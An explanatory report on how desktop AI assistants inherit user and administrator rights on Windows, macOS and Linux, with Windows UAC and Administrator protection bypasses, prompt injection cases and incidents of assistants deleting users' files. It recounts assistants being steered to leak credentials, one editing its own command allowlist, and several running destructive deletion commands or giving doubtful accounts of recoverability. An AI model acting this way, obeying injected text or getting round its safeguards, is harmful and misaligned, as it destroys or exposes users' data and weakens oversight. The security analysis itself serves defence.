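# Desktop AI assistants and account privileges: what user-level and administrator permissions limit

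## User accounts, administrator rights and what an assistant inherits

A desktop AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to act on a person's own computer. It reads and changes files, runs commands, or operates the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw. The model usually runs on a company's servers, while a local program sends it text and carries out the actions it returns. The operating system (Windows, macOS or Linux) applies the same rules to this local program as to a word processor or a game.

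Those rules depend on the user account. A standard account lets a user change their own files and settings, but not the system or other people's files. An administrator account lets a user change the whole machine, usually after they confirm a prompt. Elevation gives administrator rights to a program running with ordinary rights.

Every running program carries the identity of the user who started it, and every file has a list of who may read, change or run it. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the program's user identity against the file's list and either opens the file or returns an error. It does not check what the program is for or whether the person at the keyboard wanted the file opened.

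### Windows: tokens, lists and the split administrator

Windows represents the identity as an access token, which it creates when a user signs in. Every process (a running program) that works for that user has a copy. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, the token identifies the account, the groups it belongs to, and the privileges that come with them. A privilege is a power over the system, such as the ability to load a driver. A process can switch the privileges in its token on and off, but it cannot give itself new ones.

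Windows compares the token with the access control list attached to each file, in which each entry allows or denies certain rights to one user or group. Microsoft's *Interaction between threads and securable objects* explains that Windows goes through the list looking for entries that match the account or groups in the token, and stops when it has granted or denied the request or has no entries left. Rights from several entries add up, so someone whose group may read a file and whose own account may write to it can do both.

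Under those rules alone, any program an administrator started, even a web browser, could alter the system. Microsoft says Windows has addressed this since Vista by giving administrators two tokens. *How User Account Control works* explains that an administrator who signs in receives a full token and a standard one, from which Windows has removed the administrative privileges and group memberships. The desktop and everything the administrator opens from it run under the standard token. When a program needs the full token, User Account Control shows a prompt. An administrator can approve it by clicking Yes, but a standard user has to enter an administrator's name and password. By default the prompt appears on a separate "secure desktop" that only Windows' own processes can reach, so an assistant that controls the mouse cannot ordinarily click Yes. Windows 11 also has a stricter version, Administrator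 protection, which Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) lists as off by default.

### macOS and Linux: user IDs, sudo and root

Linux and macOS follow the older Unix scheme, in which the identity is a number, the user ID. Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits: read, write and execute for the owner, the same again for members of the group, and the same again for everybody else. Linux applies only the first set that fits, as the manual page *path_resolution(7)* explains, so rights do not add up as they do on Windows. Root, the account with user ID 0, bypasses the check altogether. (Linux has since divided root's power into separate pieces, which a program can hold one at a time.)

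People rarely sign in as root. They use sudo, which runs a command as root if a policy file on the machine permits it, normally after the user types a password. According to the manual page *sudo(8)*, once the user has typed a correct password, sudo by default does not require it again in that terminal for five minutes. An assistant working in that terminal could therefore run a command as root during those minutes without anyone retyping the password.

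A Mac has the same user IDs and the same sudo, with its own defaults. The account that a person creates while setting up a new Mac is an administrator, according to Apple's *Add a user or group on Mac*, so on a machine with one owner the everyday account is usually an administrator's. Apple's *Intro to user account types* nevertheless recommends a standard account for daily work, as Microsoft does for Windows. Scripting OS X's *Demystifying `root` on macOS, Part 1* (2018) explains that a Mac administrator who has entered a password can change system settings, install software packages, use sudo, and create, change or delete files that belong to other users. Apple's *How to enable the root user or change the root password* notes that macOS ships with root disabled, and describes sudo as safer. Root also has less power on a Mac than on Linux. Since OS X 10.11, it cannot write to certain parts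 of the system, according to Apple's *About the root user*.

### What an assistant inherits

When a user clicks an assistant's icon on Windows, the desktop program, explorer.exe, starts the assistant, which inherits explorer.exe's token. Any command shell the assistant opens inherits the token too, as do the scripts that shell runs and any connectors the assistant launches. A connector is a small program that links the assistant to an application or service, such as a mail account or a database. On Linux, a new process similarly gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*. A script can therefore read the user's tax returns without anyone having decided that it should.

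A program also inherits elevated rights from the program that starts it. If a user opens a terminal window as administrator and starts an assistant in it, the assistant and every command it runs from there have administrator rights too, and Windows does not show another prompt.

Inherited authority, which security papers call "ambient authority", means the rights a program has only because of who started it, whether or not its task needs them. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the idea to coding assistants, which run shell commands, use stored credentials and open network connections under one identity. A single session can then read a secret, run a program on it and send the result somewhere, passing the same check each time.

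Ordinary software has run with its user's permissions for decades, mostly with little harm. A photo editor running under a standard account is permitted to delete every document its user owns. It doesn't, because nobody wrote code in it to do so, and the code doesn't change from day to day. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) collects figures on unused permissions in business computing. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. The paper argues that these excess permissions persist because their holders never use most of them.

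Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue that operating systems grew up around programs with explicit control flow, and that their permissions assume a known identity with stable intent. An assistant instead selects its next action while it runs, based on the request, the files it has read and the results of its last command. Nobody can therefore inspect its code and establish that it will never delete the documents folder. A command shell has always had the same reach, but a person types each command or at least wrote the script.

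The models also do not reliably limit themselves to the rights a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer rights would have done the job. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases, even though no attacker was trying to steer them.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Attackers can steer an assistant because it reads things that other people wrote. Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that an assistant reads as data but obeys as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for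 interview, and the model may well do so.

The article's title refers to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack completely by making the database treat the form's contents only as data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training and filtering can make an injection less likely to work but may never rule it out. David C advises planning for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use any tool the model can call. For a desktop assistant with its user's full rights, those tools include the file system and a command shell.

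David C also calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate rights that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks those rights. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) traces the term to Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared mainframes. Its compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file the customer named. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

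The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, as it was designed to. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own directory and the customer who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use for a given write.

An assistant is in much the same position, since it acts with the user's authority while reading text written by strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The assistant passes the job to a finance assistant without telling it that the user had asked only for a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can verify who is calling but has no way to detect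 that the request came from the email.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista proposed a rule, which David C endorses, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A stranger who sends an email has no right to run commands on the recipient's computer, so an assistant should have no such right while reading that email. The account system doesn't help apply this rule, because the assistant's access token stays the same when it opens the message.

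### The same assistant at three levels

Some systems add permissions for each application. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how apps on Android and iOS need the user's consent before they can reach certain data, and macOS has something similar for mail, messages and other protected files. The table leaves these permissions out and covers one assistant on an ordinary Windows PC with default settings. It assumes the operating system doesn't sandbox the assistant, which would give it fewer rights than the user who started it.

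| Can the assistant... | Standard account | Administrator account, not elevated | Elevated |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the user's Documents folder? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| read SSH keys and browser sessions? | Keys yes, sessions in part | Keys yes, sessions in part | Yes |
| encrypt or delete the user's files? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| send mail as the user? | Yes, if the user is signed in to mail | Yes, if the user is signed in to mail | Yes, if the user is signed in to mail |
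| start itself at login? | Yes, for this user | Yes, for this user | Yes, for every user |
| read another user's files? | No | No | Yes |
| install a driver? | No | No | Yes |
| turn off security software? | No | No | Usually |

The SSH keys in the second row are files that let their owner log in to servers and code repositories without typing an account password. Any program running as the owner can copy them, though a key protected by a passphrase is of little use without it. Browser sessions are stored tokens that keep a person signed in to websites. Chrome on Windows long relied on a Windows feature that encrypts such data against other users of the machine, but Google (2024) acknowledges that this does not protect against a malicious program running as the logged-in user. In version 127, Chrome began tying the encryption to the application's identity, which makes the sessions harder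 to copy. An assistant that can operate the browser window doesn't need to copy them, because it can use the pages where the person is already signed in.

Mail works the same way. The mail service controls whether a message may go out under someone's name. It checks for a valid session and gets no information about what kind of account the sender has on the PC.

The last two rows follow Microsoft, which says a standard user cannot install drivers, turn off the firewall or set security policy. The word "usually" allows for some security products that block changes even by an administrator.

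The answers in the first two columns are identical, but the accounts differ in what it takes to reach the third. A standard account requires an administrator's password, while an administrator's account requires only a click, which people presumably give more readily. Until someone clicks, an assistant on an administrator's account can do no more than it could on a standard one.

As the table shows, administrator limits protect the machine and its other users but leave the user's own data exposed. This made sense on a computer like Tymshare's, where many customers shared one machine and the main danger to each was the others. On a personal laptop, there may be no other users. The things its owner would least like to lose (photographs, correspondence, work, the ability to sign in to a bank) are in the upper five rows, where the operating system allows access without administrator rights.

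Withholding administrator rights still makes recovery easier, though it does little to prevent the first loss. If an unelevated assistant wrecks its user's folders, Windows still works and the security software stays on. The assistant also cannot delete backups that another account owns and has not shared. Someone cleaning up afterwards can sign in to a second account and trust what it shows, which would not be safe if an attacker had gained administrator rights.

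*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 attacks on real products. In one, a malicious ticket in the issue tracker Jira led the code editor Cursor to leak secrets, including Amazon cloud credentials from files on the user's own computer. It worked only where the user had turned off confirmations. In another, instructions hidden in a code file got Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code to read access keys from a settings file and send them out with ping, a command for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but ping was on its list of commands to run without asking, and the keys were sent as part of the address that ping looked up. Neither attack required administrator rights, because the user's own account could already read the files and run the commands.

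In a third case, the same exposure extended to the safeguards of Sourcegraph's coding assistant, Amp. Amp kept a list of commands it could run without asking in a settings file it could edit, and an injected instruction made it add malicious commands to the list. Account permissions do not stop an assistant from changing a restriction stored among its user's own files.

### Who would write the policy

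The obvious remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the rights its task requires. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) traces the rule's formal statement to the 1970s, and operating systems have long supported it. Windows lets one program start another with a restricted copy of its token, and Linux lets an administrator create a separate user for a single service. However, someone has to decide which rights to remove, and Christodorescu and colleagues argue that nobody is in a position to do this for assistants.

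The argument starts from how the rule works on a phone. An Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of jobs, picks the permissions those jobs need from a list that Android provides, and presents them to the user. The developer is therefore writing a policy for a definite program. Because the app's code is fixed, an outsider can also analyse it and check whether a flashlight app needs to read the address book.

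An assistant has no fixed task or program. Its task comes from a request in ordinary language, which changes from one minute to the next, and its model "represents all possible programs at once", as Christodorescu and colleagues put it. Only the person making the request knows what the task is, and that person may have no security training.

In one example, a user asks a browser assistant to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The right policy would let the assistant open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The policy has to change, because the assistant now needs to read the page and no longer needs to write on it. By this time, it has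 also read comments that strangers left there. Wiping its memory and starting again would be safe, but it would lose everything it has learned about the job. Working out the new policy with the strangers' text still in view could let that text influence the result.

A vendor does seem able to set broad limits on its assistant before any task begins. It can decide that the product will work inside one folder, reach only certain network addresses and never request elevation, and the operating system can enforce all of this without knowing what the user wants done. This narrows the argument but does not refute it, because the vendor cannot know which files in that folder a given request concerns, or whether the message the assistant is about to send is the one the user had in mind. No one, therefore, sets the finer limits that would distinguish a wanted comment from an unwanted one.

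Researchers have tried to automate the writing of fine-grained permission rules. Progent, a system that sets conditions on each tool an assistant may call, can use a language model to write the rules for a given task. Christodorescu and colleagues report that it cut the share of successful attacks in a benchmark from 41.2% to 2.2%. Such systems depend on tools with clear meanings, like "send email" or "read file". They don't suit an assistant that works by clicking and typing, because a rule about mouse clicks cannot distinguish Delete from Save. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* also warns against judging permissions one at a time, since an assistant may hold several rights that each look harmless but become dangerous in sequence, for instance when it reads the output of one step and uses it to trigger another.

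The remaining candidate is the user, whom the assistant can ask to approve each step. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that people approved 93% of their coding assistant's permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it does suggest that a harmful request would reach someone already in the habit of approving prompts.

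Asking once and granting broad access has its own risks. In their main example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with the common, older kind of access token (a password substitute, unrelated to the Windows token). This gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository steered an assistant with this sort of excess access into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented that, but it would not have worked for the user's next job, fixing a failing build, which requires permission to write.

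## Windows Administrator protection: guarding the step up to administrator

On an administrator's account, programs run with ordinary rights until someone approves a prompt. But under classic User Account Control (UAC), a program can sometimes get administrator rights without a prompt. Administrator protection, a newer Windows 11 feature, is Microsoft's attempt to prevent this.

### How programs get past classic User Account Control

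Under classic UAC, an administrator's two tokens belong to the same account, so elevated and ordinary programs share a profile. The profile consists of the user's folders and their section of the registry, the database where Windows keeps settings. Ordinary programs can write to both. If an elevated program reads an instruction from either, an ordinary program can control what the elevated program does with administrator rights.

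A member of one of Microsoft's internal security teams, posting as spoofy in *Evolving the Windows User Model* (2025), gives the example of Event Viewer, a Windows tool for reading system logs. When Event Viewer opened, it looked in the user's section of the registry for the location of a second program it needed. That entry was usually missing, so Event Viewer used a protected entry instead. An ordinary program could add the missing entry, and Windows would then run, with administrator rights, whatever program the entry named.

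No prompt appeared in that attack because, since Windows 7, Microsoft has by default let some of its own programs gain administrator rights automatically to reduce the number of prompts. James Forshaw of Google Project Zero, which looks for undiscovered flaws in widely used software, wrote in January 2026 that few people change this default. He pointed to a public collection of 81 techniques for getting past UAC. Microsoft has fixed some of them, but others still work silently on current versions of Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known ones.

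Microsoft does not promise to fix UAC bypasses. Its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust, such as the separation between one user and another. When someone finds a serious way across a boundary, Microsoft intends to release a security update. The document lists UAC separately as a "defense-in-depth" feature, with "No" in the column for whether Microsoft intends to fix bypasses through security updates. Microsoft may still fix a bypass in a later version of Windows.

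This position dates from UAC's early days. Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature* quotes Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, who explained that Vista traded some security for convenience and compatibility with older programs. Russinovich wrote that because elevation was not a boundary, "potential avenues of attack, regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs."

An assistant on an administrator's account may therefore be able to gain full rights without a click or a password. An ordinary product doesn't need to do this, but an assistant with a command shell can run these techniques like any other commands, and injected text could instruct it to do so.

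### A hidden account for each administrator

Windows already had a stronger method for standard users. When someone approves a program by typing an administrator's password, the program runs under that administrator's account. The standard and administrator accounts have separate profiles, and Windows never skips the prompt. Forshaw notes that this method is hard to use safely, because somebody has to share a powerful account's password or come over and type it.

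Administrator protection gives administrators a similar arrangement without a second password. The user gets a token with ordinary rights at sign-in. The first time the user approves an elevation, Windows creates a hidden administrator account linked to the user's own. spoofy gives the example of a user called BobFoo, whose hidden account would be admin_BobFoo. The hidden account has its own profile and no password, and only certain Windows system processes can sign in to it.

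Each elevation then follows the same steps:

1. A program asks for administrator rights.
2. Windows asks the user to authorize the request, normally through Windows Hello, its system for signing in with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. The person managing the machine can choose a plain confirmation prompt instead.
3. If the user agrees, Windows signs in to the hidden account and creates a new administrator token for that program.
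4. When the program ends, Windows destroys the token. The next request starts again from the beginning.

Microsoft also removed automatic elevation, which spoofy says took away 23 self-elevating applications and about 92 programming interfaces that attackers could use. The new design fully or partly blocked all but one of the 79 known UAC bypasses that Microsoft tested. Some startup commands still elevate without a prompt, but only an administrator can edit the list.

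The token lasts until the program closes, which can be long after a task is finished. If someone leaves a terminal open as administrator all afternoon, an assistant working in it keeps administrator rights the whole time. The separate profile changes where the assistant saves things by default, but does not reduce its privileges.

The separation also causes practical problems. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) warns that an elevated program saves files to the hidden account's Documents folder by default, where the user may not think to look, and doesn't pick up the user's settings for that program. Microsoft adds that elevated programs can't use the user's single sign-on credentials, which open work accounts without another login. It advises against turning the feature on for machines that need Hyper-V, the Windows system for running virtual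 machines, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux. This could rule it out for some assistant users, since developers often rely on both.

### Release, default setting and status

In May 2025 Microsoft planned to turn Administrator protection on by default "very soon". An optional update brought it to Windows 11 that October, but by December 1 Microsoft had disabled it because of an application compatibility problem. Microsoft began rolling it out again on August 27, 2026. According to Microsoft's release notes *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), it is off by default, and people can enable it through Group Policy or Intune, tools used mostly by organizations. Windows Report's *KB5079492 (Dev) & KB5079491 (Beta) Bring Administrator Protection Toggle* describes a simpler switch in Settings, which Microsoft added to test versions of Windows. Most administrators' PCs probably still use classic UAC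 in late 2026.

When Microsoft announced Administrator protection, it called the feature a new security boundary and promised to fix any reported security bugs. In the August 2026 release notes, however, Microsoft says the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary" and that it makes attacks on elevation harder. The feature is also not on the list of boundaries in Microsoft's servicing criteria, last revised in May 2026.

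Microsoft has still been fixing bypasses of Administrator protection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records one from June 2026, rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity, that let someone already signed in to the machine get past the protection. Later builds of Windows are not vulnerable. Microsoft treats these bypasses better than it treats UAC bypasses, but the August wording leaves it unclear whether it is committed to fixing future ones.

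The new wording is also a little odd, because the hidden account is a separate user and Microsoft recognizes a boundary between users. A flaw that let the main user's programs alter the hidden account's files would seem to cross that boundary, whatever Microsoft calls Administrator protection itself.

### When an assistant runs an installer

When a user asks an assistant to set up a printer, the assistant may download the manufacturer's installer and try to run it. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* explains that Windows inspects the file first. Many installers include a manifest, a short description of the program that can state which rights it requires. For older programs without that statement, Windows checks for signs that the file is an installer, such as "setup" in its name.

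If the installer needs administrator rights, Windows refuses to start it with the assistant's ordinary token. One Windows function returns an error to the assistant. Another, ShellExecute, handles that error by passing the request to a system service, which can show the user a prompt. An assistant that gets the error can therefore try again with ShellExecute.

If the user approves, the service starts the installer as a new process with administrator rights, while the assistant keeps its ordinary token. With Administrator protection on, the installer runs under the hidden account, and Windows destroys its token when it finishes. But whatever it installed remains, and a driver or background service can keep running with extensive rights long afterward.

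An assistant can still install plenty of software on a PC without triggering an elevation prompt. Microsoft recommends that programs meant for one user install without elevation, and Windows 11 by default lets people install signed packages in its MSIX format without administrator rights.

The secure desktop normally keeps an ordinary assistant from answering the prompt. Windows also gives each program an integrity level, which is medium for ordinary programs and high for elevated ones. According to Microsoft, a rule called User Interface Privilege Isolation lets a program send simulated clicks and keystrokes only to programs at its own level or below.

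This block on input still applies after the user approves the installer. If the installer has several pages of options, the assistant cannot click through them, so the user has to finish the installation. The assistant may not be able to tell why its clicks have no effect, because Windows does not report that this rule blocked them.

Some settings weaken these protections. Classic UAC has a slider with four levels, and the second lowest shows prompts on the ordinary desktop. At the lowest, "Never notify", Windows approves every elevation request from an administrator without a prompt. An assistant on such an account could run the printer installer with full rights while its user was away. On a standard account, the same setting makes Windows refuse every request.

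Windows lets some programs bypass most of the input restrictions so that accessibility software can work. A screen reader, for example, has to read and operate every window, including elevated ones, or its user could not manage the computer. Google Project Zero (2026) explains that to get this exemption, a program must declare that it needs the access, have a signature the machine trusts, and be in a folder that only administrators can change. Windows then starts it without a prompt. Microsoft's *User Account Control* describes a further setting that lets these programs turn off the secure desktop when a standard user gets a prompt.

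A vendor could presumably build a desktop assistant to meet the same conditions. This would help a disabled user who relies on the assistant to operate the whole machine. It would also make a successful prompt injection more dangerous, because the assistant could type commands into any administrator terminal the user had left open.

### What Google Project Zero found

Microsoft invited Forshaw to examine Administrator protection while it was still in test versions of Windows, and provided a design document. Forshaw looked for ways to get administrator rights without a prompt, take over a program already running under the hidden account, or tamper with that account's profile. Forshaw found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently.

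Some were old UAC bypasses that were already public, and others came from mistakes in the new feature. One depended on five separate Windows behaviors, and Forshaw found it hard to say which was the bug. He had known about part of this combination for years but had never found a practical use for it under classic UAC. It became usable because Administrator protection creates a new sign-in session for every elevation, a change that was supposed to improve security.

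Five of the nine involved the exception for accessibility software. These programs still ran under the user's account and profile, so the new separation did not cover them, but they could run at the same high integrity level as elevated programs. An attacker who got code into one of them could use it to take over an elevated program, even though that program belonged to the hidden account.

Microsoft fixed all nine flaws, some before the October 2025 release and others in later security updates. Accessibility programs now run with a reduced version of the hidden account's token, which separates them from the user's profile. Neowin reported that Project Zero published one flaw after Microsoft failed to patch it properly.

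Forshaw praised Microsoft for responding quickly but argued that more rigorous testing would have caught many of the old bypasses. Microsoft's own results from January 2025 had looked much more reassuring, with 78 of 79 known techniques at least partly blocked. The test seems to have been a good measure of progress against those techniques but a poor guide to what someone with Forshaw's knowledge of Windows would find.

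By February 2026, Forshaw still thought it too early to say whether the feature would succeed as a boundary. He considered it an improvement on classic UAC, provided Microsoft turned it on by default, but said the safest way to use Windows was never to run as an administrator. Many people do run as administrators, and Petri's *What Is Windows 11 Administrator Protection?* points out that Windows 11 sets up an administrator account by default.

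A boundary like this works only as long as nobody has found its remaining flaws, and AI models that can search for them could find them sooner.

### Approving what an assistant asks for

Even a flawless boundary would let through whatever the user approves. Forshaw expects malware to keep getting administrator rights by pressing people to accept the prompt. The prompt identifies a program, but that program may do something the user doesn't expect. In a case spoofy describes, a legitimate program loads a malicious component from an unprotected folder. The user sees a prompt for the legitimate program and has no way to know about the component.

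Assistants add a further difficulty because they also tell the user why the prompt has appeared. Suppose the assistant setting up the printer reads a help page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to run a command as administrator. The assistant tells the user that the printer needs one more step, and a prompt then appears naming a genuine Windows tool from Microsoft. The user expects the prompt and has a plausible reason for it, so may well approve.

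A fingerprint shows that the right person is at the computer, but that person can still misunderstand the request. A user who approves it by mistake becomes a confused deputy, using legitimate rights on behalf of a stranger whose words arrived through the assistant.

Requiring more than a click to approve a prompt may at least make people pause. According to a Microsoft support article, several customers required administrators to enter credentials because the administrators were clicking through prompts without checking them. Windows Hello could have a similar effect, although looking at a camera takes less effort than typing a password. But administrator protection produces more prompts than classic UAC, which could strengthen the habit of approving them.

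On a Mac or Linux machine, the nearest equivalent is the sudo password prompt. Like Administrator protection, sudo runs the approved command under a different account, root. The user can often see the exact command in the terminal, which is more informative than a program's name. But the prompt doesn't appear on a secure desktop. If the assistant controls the terminal, the password passes through the assistant's software, which could record it.

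Sudo can also limit a user to particular commands. Forshaw would have liked Microsoft to build something closer to that, so that users could grant specific extra access for certain tasks. For example, an assistant could then get permission to change the system clock without also being able to install a driver. With Administrator protection, approving either request gives the program a full administrator token.

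## Deleted files: accidents that needed no administrator rights

A program can delete its user's files without triggering an elevation prompt, because the user's account already has permission to delete them. In 2025 and 2026, people using assistants from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reported losing project folders, family photographs and whole drives this way.

Most of these losses came from terminal commands. When someone deletes a file with the mouse, Windows or macOS usually moves it to the Recycle Bin or Trash, where it can stay for weeks. The commands `rmdir` on Windows and `rm` on macOS and Linux skip that step. Assistants that work through a command shell tend to use them because they are quick and can delete many files at once.

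### An emptied drive and an overwritten project

In November 2025 Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer, was using Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool, to build a small program for rating and sorting photographs. Windows Central reports that the program's server needed a restart, which meant clearing its cache of temporary files. Tassos asked Antigravity to do it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the assistant ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive.

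Two confirmation prompts could have stopped the deletion. Tassos had turned on Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without confirmation. The `rmdir` command normally prompts for confirmation before deleting a whole folder tree, but the `/q` option turned that prompt off.

Tassos posted the conversation and an 11-minute video, so the loss is fairly well supported. The explanation is less well supported, because it comes from the assistant's own review of the logs. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating. Recovery largely failed, but the AI Incident Database has a report that most of the files were backed up on another drive. Tassos accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool and put the rest on its maker for not blocking an obviously dangerous command.

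In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, lost a user's files without running a deletion command. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, had asked it to move some coding experiments into a new folder. Its command to create the folder failed, but it carried on as if the folder existed. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) gives Gupta's reconstruction of what followed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist gives the file that folder's name instead. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last remained.

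That reconstruction may be incomplete. The Windows `move` command normally requires confirmation before replacing a file when someone types it at a prompt, and it is unclear why it didn't here. Gupta published a full transcript of the session, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, but ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that his GitHub post is no longer available. Slashdot reports that Google did not answer questions from the news site Mashable.

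Asking Gupta to approve each step would probably not have helped much, because the commands would have looked like the move he had requested. The assistant needed to check that the new folder existed before moving anything into it.

Its closing message contained a confession of "gross incompetence" and a guess that the folder command "likely failed silently". Such messages can sound authoritative, but an assistant may have no more information about the cause than its user does, and it can be wrong about whether the data is recoverable. That same month, the online coding service Replit deleted a company's database, and its assistant told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that it could not be restored. Lemkin tried the rollback feature anyway and it worked, according to ITPro.

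### A photo collection deleted with permission

In early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine but can change files in folders the user shares with it. dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* reports that Cowork asked permission to delete files it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. Cowork then deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photographs at more than 15,000.

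Davidov posted a screenshot of Claude's explanation, which Futurism quotes. Claude attributed the loss to a script that ran `rm -rf` on a folder it had taken to be empty. The command deletes a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation. The screenshot is evidence that Claude gave this explanation, but not that the explanation is correct.

Unlike Tassos, Davidov did get a confirmation request. It described temporary files, and the script deleted something else.

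The photographs weren't in the Trash, and there was no backup in Time Machine, Apple's backup program. The desktop was synchronized with iCloud, but iCloud had already copied the deletion. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* reports that Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. The feature restored the photographs because Davidov had noticed the loss within that period.

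### Codex and the home folder

The best-documented cause comes from OpenAI, which investigated several losses. In July 2026, users of its new model GPT-5.6 Sol began reporting deleted files. *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026) collects some of the posts. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote that the model had deleted almost all the files on a Mac. Another developer lost a production database, and a third lost some files but had backups.

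Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, replied that OpenAI had looked into "a handful" of reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the most common case, the user had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and without auto review, an automatic check that rejects high-risk actions. The model then tried to point `$HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder. While cleaning up, it deleted the real home folder by mistake.

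Presumably the change hadn't taken effect, or had lapsed by the time the cleanup command ran. This mistake is easy to make because a setting changed in one shell session doesn't carry over to the next.

Sottiaux said OpenAI did not want this behavior even in full-access mode, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. By August, Codex was checking the target of a deletion command before running it, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse such settings for temporary folders and trained its models further against destructive behavior.

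Anthropic's Claude Code has deleted home folders in similar ways. Willison (2025) records a December 2025 case in which a cleanup command listed three project folders and then `~/`, shorthand for the home folder. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* described an assistant that deleted a developer's profile folder after mistaking it for a temporary backup. Another developer lost a 700 GB home folder while testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

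### Whether another account would have helped

A standard account would almost certainly not have saved the files in any of the four main cases. The user's own account could change Gupta's project, Davidov's photographs and the home folders that Codex deleted. Tassos's files were on a second drive (D:), where Windows by default lets any signed-in user change or delete most files.

The other protections vary more from case to case:

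| Case | Standard account | Limit to the project or task folder | Recycle Bin or Trash | Earlier snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, D: drive | No help | Would have saved most files | Would have helped, but the command skipped it | Would have helped |
| Gemini CLI, project files | No help | Doubtful | No help, because the files were overwritten | Would have helped |
| Claude Cowork, photographs | No help | No help, because the photographs were in the folder | Would have helped, but the command skipped it | Would have helped |
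| Codex, home folder | No help | Would have saved most files | Would have helped, but the command skipped it | Would have helped |

A snapshot records the files as they stood at one moment, so that a user can restore them later. Of these protections, only a snapshot would have worked in all four cases, provided someone had set it up beforehand.

Gemini CLI apparently already had a folder limit. In its closing message, which frontpage reproduces, the assistant said it could not search outside the project directory. This limit didn't protect the files inside the directory. If the new folder was meant to go outside the project, a stricter limit that also stopped commands from writing there might have blocked the faulty moves.

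Folder limits can also fail because of Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another location on the disk. In September 2026 Claude Code deleted 48,000 files after mishandling junctions, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives the time as just over 100 seconds, so anyone watching would have had little chance to step in. A limit that checks only the path in a command could approve a deletion that appears to be inside the project but removes files elsewhere. The operating system can avoid this by checking where the file really is.

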